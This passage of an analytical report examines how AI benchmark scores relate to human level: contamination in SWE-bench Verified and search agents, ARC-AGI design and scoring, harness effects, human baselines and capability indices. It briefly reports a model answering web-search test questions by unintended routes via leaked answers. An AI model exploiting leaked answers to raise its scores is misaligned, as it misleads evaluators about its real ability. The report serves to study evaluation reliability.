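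OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Each of the three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced parts of the original repair or the task text for some tasks. The published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's number and gave details of the report and the exact change to one line of code. It is hard to explain this without exposure to the task or its solution.
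- GPT-5.2 received part of the report, which said what the program should stop doing and when. A good programmer could have guessed much of the repair from that.
- Claude quoted lines that the repair had removed. They show that Claude had seen the project's code, but a model gets those lines during the test anyway.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks that any model had memorised, so nobody can put a value of c into the formula. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but not how much more likely. Still, the faulty tests and the recalled solutions together are good reasons to retire the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also rates it "Flawed".

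### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can find the answers to test items online even if its training data didn't include them. NIST calls this solution contamination and notes that it can affect items written after the model's release. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) demonstrated it on several common tests, including SimpleQA, whose questions and answers are on public websites.

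In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this contamination matters on six medical tests. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a system that searches the web and reads the pages it finds. A language model checked whether those pages revealed the answer to each test question. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the model judged that they did for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%).

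The system erred on about 5% of these 507 exposed questions and about 15% of the others. If it had erred equally often on both, its error rate on the full set would have been about two and a half points higher than the actual 12.7%. Searching lowered the full-set error rate by about 15 points, from 27.5%, so most of the benefit probably came from legitimate research. This estimate is approximate because the exposed questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

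Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The system got 24.8% of them right overall and 20.8% of those where its search results included no suspicious website. But a suspicious website may not contain the answer, and Wang and colleagues found that merely having one in the search results doesn't reliably help. The pages revealed the answer to only three questions. Without those three, the system's accuracy is 23.3%, or 1.5 points lower.

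Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing test. It got 99 right with search and 97 without, so seeing those pages can have made little difference to its score. But the test is old and widely copied, and training data may have helped the system get some of the 97 right. Anthropic found something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 on a web search test. After the company blocked the leaks, the model still correctly answered most of the questions it had earlier answered by unintended routes.

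Models can also solve search tasks from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of web research, without internet access. The model may have solved some of them from general knowledge and others because it remembered the test. In either case, the error rate with search measures the ability to search less well than its users probably assume.

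If people in the human baseline are allowed to search the web, they can also find the leaked answers, so the evaluator has to block the same pages for them and for the model.

### Ways of detecting contamination

Developers and outside researchers can search the training data for passages that overlap with the test. When developers don't publish their data, researchers can search the web for the items and assume that models trained on what they find. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice tests and found contamination in 1% to 47% of the items, depending on the test. The models did better on the contaminated items in two of the tests, but contamination made little difference in MMLU. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of c. A web search also misses private data, and a reworded or translated item may no longer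 match.

Test builders can put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can remove any document that contains it from their training data. This works only if developers filter for the string and everyone who copies the test also copies the string. A forum post that discusses one question will rarely include it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included a document that contains it, but a model that can't reproduce it may still have seen the test items.

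Researchers can also give a model part of an item and ask it to complete the rest, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. An exact match on unusual wording is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training, but a failure to complete the item proves little. Li and Flanigan found eight examples of a film review task in the training data of the model Alpaca, but Alpaca produced none when asked. For two news datasets, another model, Vicuna, produced examples that their search of its training data had missed.

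Comparing results by date doesn't require searching the training data or getting the model to reveal what it has seen. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT models' success on programming and mathematics problems published before and after the end of their training data. Success was related to both a problem's release date and how often it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. This approach can detect contamination that text searches miss, but it also picks up changes in difficulty, and popular problems may be popular partly because they are easy. Human error rates for each period would help separate contamination from difficulty.

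### Ways of keeping items unseen

Keeping the items private is the most direct protection, but it isn't complete. To test a model that runs on a company's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but they kept some extra problems out of GSM1k to check for a leak later. Outsiders also can't inspect private items for faults like those reviewers later found in SimpleQA. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends keeping the items secret, publishing the procedures and putting an independent body in charge. That would help with trust, but readers would still depend on that body to find wrong answers in the key.

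New items protect a test only until the next round of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a programming test that keeps adding problems from three competition websites and compares their dates with each model's training date. The test's builders have to keep finding new problems, and these may closely resemble old ones. Each new set can also differ in difficulty, so the human error rate from an old set no longer applies. To track the distance from human level, an evaluator has to test new people on each set, or mix old and new items and test people on both.

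Test builders can also publish the questions and withhold the labels, as the organisers of the ImageNet competition did. The new ImageNet labels of 2026 gave similar protection while they were unpublished. But a developer can pay people to label the items again, and someone who submits many slightly different sets of answers can learn from the scores which answers are right. Hidden labels also don't help when the answers are already public. For example, the repairs in SWE-bench Verified came from open software projects, and most SimpleQA answers are on Wikipedia.

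## ARC-AGI and tasks chosen because machines fail them

Another way to keep a test fresh is to make every task unlike anything the system has seen. François Chollet, then at Google, built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on this principle in 2019. ARC and its successors, the ARC-AGI tests, are now among the best-known measures of how far AI is from general intelligence.

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example "objects fall down". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the colour of every cell in the output. With ten colours, even a 5 × 5 output has 10²⁵ possible forms, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong. An answer counts as an error if even one cell differs from the single grid in the answer key for that input. Evaluators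 commonly allow two tries.

### Chollet's argument

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that skill at a task doesn't show how a system acquired it. Developers can raise skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with an ability that is useful for many other tasks, but a chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A test of this should use unfamiliar tasks that need only knowledge almost everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist.

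The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If people pick up a task easily and a machine can't, the machine is not yet AGI by this definition. The foundation looks for such tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version of the tests is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

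One such task is enough to show that a gap exists, but it is much less clear that the share of them a machine fails shows its size, because the designers looked for tasks that machines fail. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that ARC tasks have a very specific structure, in which the solver has to find the simplest rule and only one answer is correct. Many problems outside the test don't have this structure.

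### Three versions

ARC-AGI-1, the original set, remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 55.5%. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a similar hidden set, and 88% when it used far more computing, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) found several faults in the first version of ARC-AGI. Competitors in 2020 had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private tasks, which gave entrants thousands of scores to learn from. *ARC-AGI-2* kept the format but combined several rules in one task, or made a rule depend on its context.

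These were some of the scores on 14 May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, a 2024 competition entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 34.5% | 3.0% |

Chollet and colleagues don't consider scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 meaningful. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model and limited computing power. Commercial models didn't have these limits, and by March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation was citing their progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that they excelled at reasoning.

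It also believed that some of the progress came from training on similar tasks, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data, though not necessarily on the private tasks. A developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, so keeping the test items secret offers little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

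ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Each is a series of levels on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The 110 non-public games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation tests commercial models on the 55 "semi-private" games. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

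### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

None of these ARC-AGI-3 scores is the share of games a model won. For each level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the model used. The level score is then

min(1.15, h/a)²,

and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for finding a trick that skips most of a level. (The paper gives the maximum level score as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%.)

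Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model finishes three levels, the first in 20 actions and the next two in 40 each, before getting stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

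A score of 62.7% can therefore come from very different records. A model gets this score if it finishes every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matches the baseline in 63% of the games and never finishes a level in the other 37%.

Squaring also makes progress look steeper. If a model's efficiency, h/a, rises from 20% to 80% on every level, its score rises from 4% to 64%. The foundation chose squaring to penalise wasteful play heavily, but a reader who mistakes the score for a success rate will overestimate how suddenly models improved.

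### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference is in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

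| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are the highest in each column, so they also come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both scores use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score.

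OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

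According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to prefer the Standard harness for ranking models from different companies. For comparing models with people, the adapter seems closer to equal conditions, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter is also a general feature of OpenAI's products, unlike a harness built around particular games. ARC Prize had tested a game-specific harness with Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised the score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0.0% in another.

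Scores from the two columns aren't comparable. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the latter came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is between the standard set-up scores, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain.

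With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement OpenAI published. But the foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. These scores don't cover Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

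### The average person and a panel of ten

People often quote 60% as the average human score on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. Both can be true because they describe different baselines.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, who received a fee and $5 for each task they solved. They report three success rates, all above the commonly cited 60%. People solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including many from tasks that the researchers later dropped. For the final set, the rate was 66% of test grids, or 75% when the researchers grouped the results by task. The researchers counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a hard task and left it to earn money on others was counted as failing it. These rates may therefore understate what people could do if they kept trying.

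The 100% comes from the selection rule. A task stayed in the test only if at least two people had solved it, and between two and ten people tried each one. Suppose that each person solves a task with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of ten succeed is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

For p = 0.6, that is 99.8%. So a task that 40% of people fail will almost always count as solvable by humans. Even quite hard tasks can pass:

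| Chance that one person solves the task | At least 2 of 2 | At least 2 of 5 | At least 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 20% | 4% | 26% | 62% |

A test builder could write tasks that only one person in five can solve, show each to ten people, and keep the roughly 62% that at least two of them solved. Humans would have "solved 100%" of this test, although the average person would fail about 80% of it. ARC-AGI-2 is much easier for people than that, but the 100% figure doesn't show how much easier.

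The panel is a reasonable standard for judging whether a machine can do everything that some untrained person can do, which is close to the foundation's definition of AGI. But it far overstates what a typical person can do. A model that solved 80% of ARC-AGI-2 would score 20 points below the panel but above the average human attempt.

The same problem affects ARC-AGI-3, where ten people tried each game and at least two had to finish it. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. If four of ten people finish a level in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 40. The six who didn't finish don't affect the baseline, but a model that didn't finish would score zero.

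OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that 100% is a high bar, but the estimate is plausible given how the scoring works. The semi-private games are harder, so the average tester would presumably score lower there. Astra's 62.7% may therefore be higher than the average person's score, even though it is 37 points below the baseline.

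The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems scoring below 1%. The human figure means that at least two of ten people finished each game, while the AI figure is a single player's average efficiency. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't measure the gap between humans and AI, though that gap was certainly large in March 2026.

### Why the scores don't form one trend

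The best score on the newest version of ARC-AGI fell sharply in March 2025 and again in March 2026 because the foundation changed the tasks, not because any model got worse. The score had risen for five years before the first drop and recovered before the second.

The ARC-AGI series has no fixed task distribution. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 90% of systems solve the simplest transformations in ARC-AGI-1, while success on multi-step reasoning is below 10%. Changing the mix of tasks would therefore change the score, as changing the mix of animals and objects did on ImageNet. With each new version, the designers shift the mix towards tasks that current systems do badly. ARC-AGI-3 also uses a different unit from the first two versions.

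SimpleQA kept a question only if a model had got it wrong. The foundation describes no such check on individual ARC-AGI tasks. Instead, it selected tasks mainly by designing kinds of puzzles that models had struggled with, such as those in which a symbol gets its meaning within the task. The effect on the score is similar, because the designers were aiming for a low score at release.

Researchers can sometimes put two tests on a common scale by giving both to the same systems, and capability indices depend on such overlaps. Among the systems tested in May 2025, o3 and o3-mini were 18.5 points apart on ARC-AGI-1, but both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, in the range that Chollet and colleagues attribute to noise. When nearly every existing system fails a new version, researchers can't use those systems' scores to relate its scale to the old one. Later systems can help if they score well above zero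 on the new version before they reach the top of the old one.

Chollet anticipated part of this objection in 2019. He discussed the complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds, and answered that the earlier goals had tested skills when they should have tested the ability to acquire them. This may justify replacing a test, but it doesn't make scores on the old and new tests comparable.

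### Whether the search for hard tasks can be the measure

A defender of the series can accept all this and argue that the real measure is how hard it is to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, rather than the individual scores. Such tasks should become rarer as machines approach general intelligence, and on this view the gap would be closed when no more could be found.

This is a better argument than any single score offers. Suppose that a machine fails a share f of all the tasks that people find easy, and that a builder keeps only those it fails. The builder needs 1/f candidates on average for each task kept:

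| Share of easy tasks that the machine fails (f) | Candidates for each task kept | Machine's error rate on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |

The error rate is the same in every row, while the number of candidate tasks grows as the machine improves. To use that number, the builder has to record every candidate, including the ones that machines solved, and the reason for each rejection. The builder also has to record the systems used for the check, the standard for "easy", and the designers' effort. Effort matters because designers might find weaknesses faster with practice, or run out of ideas while many weaknesses remain.

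The foundation tested people on 414 candidate games and released 135, but it hasn't published how many of the others it rejected because people couldn't solve them, because they resembled existing games, or because AI found them easy. The developers often found it harder to think of games than to program them. That doesn't show that AI had few weaknesses to target, because the games also couldn't resemble existing ones.

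How long each version lasted is a rougher indicator of whether tasks that people find easy and AI fails are getting scarcer. ARC-AGI-1 took about five years to approach saturation, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, or 99.9% with the adapter, in about six months. This fits with such tasks getting scarcer, although money and attention also increased over the period. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Few members of the public would find either easy. If the next test drops the rule that tasks should be easy for people, it could be because suitable tasks have become hard to find, but the foundation doesn't give this as its reason.

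With a full record of candidates, an evaluator could also report f directly, as an ordinary error rate on tasks that nobody has filtered by machine failure. This rate would still depend on which tasks the designers thought of, so the series would need to produce candidates in a fixed way before f could show a trend.

### Right grids from unintended rules

ARC's designers want to know whether a solver has found the rule, but only the grid is scored. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked both in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked models for both the grid and the rule in words. Human answers came from an earlier study. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples,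 or wrong.

In one task, the output is the colour in the middle of the input. The text version of the puzzle uses numbers to stand for colours, and Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest numbers, sorted them and took the second smallest. Although the numbers are arbitrary, this rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right with text input, medium effort and programming tools, while people got 73%. About 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Counting only right grids with the intended rule puts people clearly ahead, with at most 68% to o3's roughly 55%.

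The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, people would also score about 54%. That is unlikely, but the size of the human lead still isn't well established. People also saw pictures while the models got numbers, which may have led the models to use rules about numbers.

When the models were also given pictures, the grid score instead understated how often they understood the puzzle. With the same tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

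Whether an unintended rule should count against a solver depends on what the score is for. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, since a few examples usually fit more than one rule. But a solver that relies on the colour codes will fail when the colours change, and a person who saw only its right answers would not expect the failure.

### Judging a grid as well as producing one

Another way to find out whether a solver has the rule is to ask for other things that the rule makes possible. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the examples from 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and set them five further jobs for each:

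- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five given pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

A model passed a task only if it did all five correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right output grid for 87.6% of the tasks but passed only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 got far fewer grids right (63.4%) but passed about as many tasks (38.6%). On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, no model passed more than 8%.

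Judging given pairs was among the hardest jobs, especially when the wrong output came from a person. These are the models' error rates on single pairs:

| Model | Accepts a human error, public tasks | Rejects a valid pair, public tasks | Accepts a human error, new tasks | Rejects a valid pair, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2% | 5.1% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 5.5% | 60.4% | 22.9% |
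| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.7% | 1.8% | 65.0% | 4.9% |

The public tasks were probably in the models' training data, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also designed some of the errors in the new tasks, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

A pair marked invalid in the answer key can still follow some other rule that fits the examples. To see whether this explained the mistakes, the researchers examined cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another job wrong. On the public tasks, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes didn't come from applying a different rule consistently.

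The models mostly used low effort settings. Passing all five jobs is also hard for people, since someone who succeeded at each job 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of the tasks. The researchers didn't give the five jobs to a group of people. For the new tasks, they only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right output grid. The results show that a correct grid is weak evidence that a model can use the rule in other ways, but they don't measure how far models are from human level on those other uses.

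## Combining many error rates into one measure of general capability

An error rate on ImageNet or ARC-AGI depends on that test's items, so claims about general capability usually draw on many tests. A plain average of their error rates changes whenever someone adds an easy test, and few systems have taken all the same tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with both problems by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together.

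### One gap in ability, many gaps in error

In the theory's basic formula, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates abilities. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose that a is 1 for every item, a person has an ability of 2 and a model has an ability of 1. Their error rates then depend on the difficulty of the items:

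| Difficulty (b) | Person's error | Model's error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 |
| 0 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 1.6 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.03 |

The gap in ability is one unit in every row. An evaluator could make the model look almost human-level by choosing very easy or very hard items, or far behind by choosing items of medium difficulty.

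The odds give a steadier comparison. At b = 0, the person gives 7.4 right answers for each wrong one and the model gives 2.7. At b = −3, they give 148 and 55. The person's odds are 2.7 times the model's in both cases, and if the formula holds, this ratio is the same at any difficulty.

Grading mistakes can still distort this comparison when errors are rare. At b = −3, the hypothetical grader from the first section would shrink the apparent gap in ability from 1 unit to 0.35.

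### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

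The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in one recent version. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A ten-point gain on the index can lower error rates by quite different amounts from one benchmark to another. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected error rate falls from 61% to 41% on WeirdML and from 75% to 28% on ARC-AGI.

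The index is useful for comparing models across several years, even after the older tests have become too easy. It doesn't show how far any model is from human level, because neither of its fixed points is a person. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability, but an IQ of 100 is the average of a human population, and an index of 150 has no such meaning. Epoch says the index's absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

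The size of the gaps between models is also disputable. Epoch says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that benchmark data may only show which model is better, not by how much. The equal steps depend partly on the choice of curve, and a different rising curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. If a person were added to the index, it would show whether they were ahead of a model more reliably than it would show the size of the gap.

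### Percentiles of skilled adults

The "Levels of AGI" framework adds people by ranking them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
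| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system qualifies for a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models "emerging" overall but "competent" at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

A few very poor human scores can distort an average much more than a percentile, but percentiles depend on who counts as skilled. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults can read Portuguese, and a system translates it better than 50 of them. The system is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the 95th percentile of all adults. The skilled group is fairly obvious for translation, but for naming dog breeds it could be dog owners or show judges.

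Estimating percentiles also requires testing many people. The five labellers on ImageNet were too few to separate the 90th percentile from the 99th. A percentile rank still depends on which items the test includes, as the mix of animals and objects on ImageNet showed. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a clear classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they don't provide.

### Ten areas of human ability

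*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tasks test abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that also underlies most major IQ tests. An AI can score up to 10% in each of ten areas, for a total of up to 100%.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in two areas and zero in one. Neither model is current, but their scores show how much the overall score depends on the rule for combining the areas.

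Adding up the ten areas lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person's functioning, and tries a range of exponents for combining the scores. One such method raises each area's score, as a share of its maximum, to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. A lower p gives weaknesses more influence. Applied to the published scores, it gives:

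| Exponent (p) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 scores a little more than halfway to AGI under the first rule and zero under the last. The geometric mean is clearly too harsh to track progress, since a zero in any one area makes the whole score zero, but the theory of human abilities doesn't determine which exponent is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The theory fixes the list of areas, but evaluators still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how much weight to give each area and how to combine the results.

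### The whole world as the human baseline

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that comparisons between AI and people depend on a benchmark's mix of tasks and on who happened to take it. They therefore use separate scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and take everyone alive as the reference group, rather than just the people tested.

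An item's level on a scale is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, everyone can answer an item at level 0, one person in ten can answer at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2. A machine that solves reasoning items at level 2 can therefore do what about one person in a hundred can do.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated p with the help of language models:

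1. They collected text-only questions with known human success rates. The sources were the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests, a reasoning test from the health study UK Biobank, and a set of 401 questions called ReliabilityBench.
2. A language model rated how much each question demanded of each ability, from 0 to 5 or more, using a set of written rubrics called ADeLe.
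3. Language models read each question, its answer, its success rate and a description of the people who had taken it. They then estimated the success rate for a random person anywhere in the world.
4. For each ability, the researchers selected the questions that demanded it at least as much as any other. They converted the estimated success rates to levels with a base of 10, and fitted a straight line to the average at each rubric level. If the line's slope is m, the new base is B = 10^m.

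In one PISA question, students use a given formula to calculate a man's walking speed. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds in the sample answered correctly. The language model is prompted to estimate the share of the world's population that would do so, considering factors including schooling, forgetting, ageing and health. With a hypothetical estimate of 5%, the question's level would rise from 0.7 to 1.3.

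The fourth step is needed because one level on a rubric doesn't mean the same thing for every ability. The researchers found a base of 5.1 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension and expression, so going up three levels divides the share of people who succeed by about 130 for knowledge but only about 4 for comprehension. Without this correction, a model at level 4 on both scales would seem equally exceptional in each.

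However, the fitted lines are rough. The line for understanding other people's minds even sloped the wrong way, probably because there were few difficult questions of that kind.

### How well the extrapolation works

Romero and colleagues checked the language models' estimates on groups with known results. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who had taken the test. They also report how close the subgroup's own rate was to the full group's, which shows how well one could do without a language model:

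| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, subgroup's rate | Correlation, language models | Correlation, subgroup's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the best language model cut the error by more than half. On TIMSS, the models did about as well as reusing the subgroup's rate, or worse, and they were worse at identifying which questions were harder. The two kinds of figure may average over the subgroups differently, but the models clearly added little on TIMSS.

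Their estimates were best for countries such as the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results. In another group of countries, including Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. This is a serious problem for the method, because it is meant to correct for populations that the usual samples leave out.

Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world in this way, and they seem to depend heavily on which language model makes them. For TIMSS questions, Romero and colleagues report average "errors" of about 9 points for DeepSeek's world estimates and 43 to 45 points for those of the other four models. No true world figures exist, so these "errors" are presumably distances from the success rates in the original sample. If so, DeepSeek's estimates imply a very different world population from the one the other models' estimates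 imply.

Using the world population as the reference group makes "human level" easier to reach, because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues answer that the reference group only sets the unit, as an agreed length sets the metre, and that evaluators can place students or experts on the same scale. That is a good answer for comparing groups of people, but the scale works for comparing people with machines only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for machines.

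### Whether people and machines find the same items hard

Item response theory makes the same assumption by giving each item one difficulty for everyone. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Three sets of human labels were 82% to 83% accurate. The researchers trained 13 image classifiers on human labels for 40,000 photographs, and these were 84% to 90% accurate on 10,000 others.

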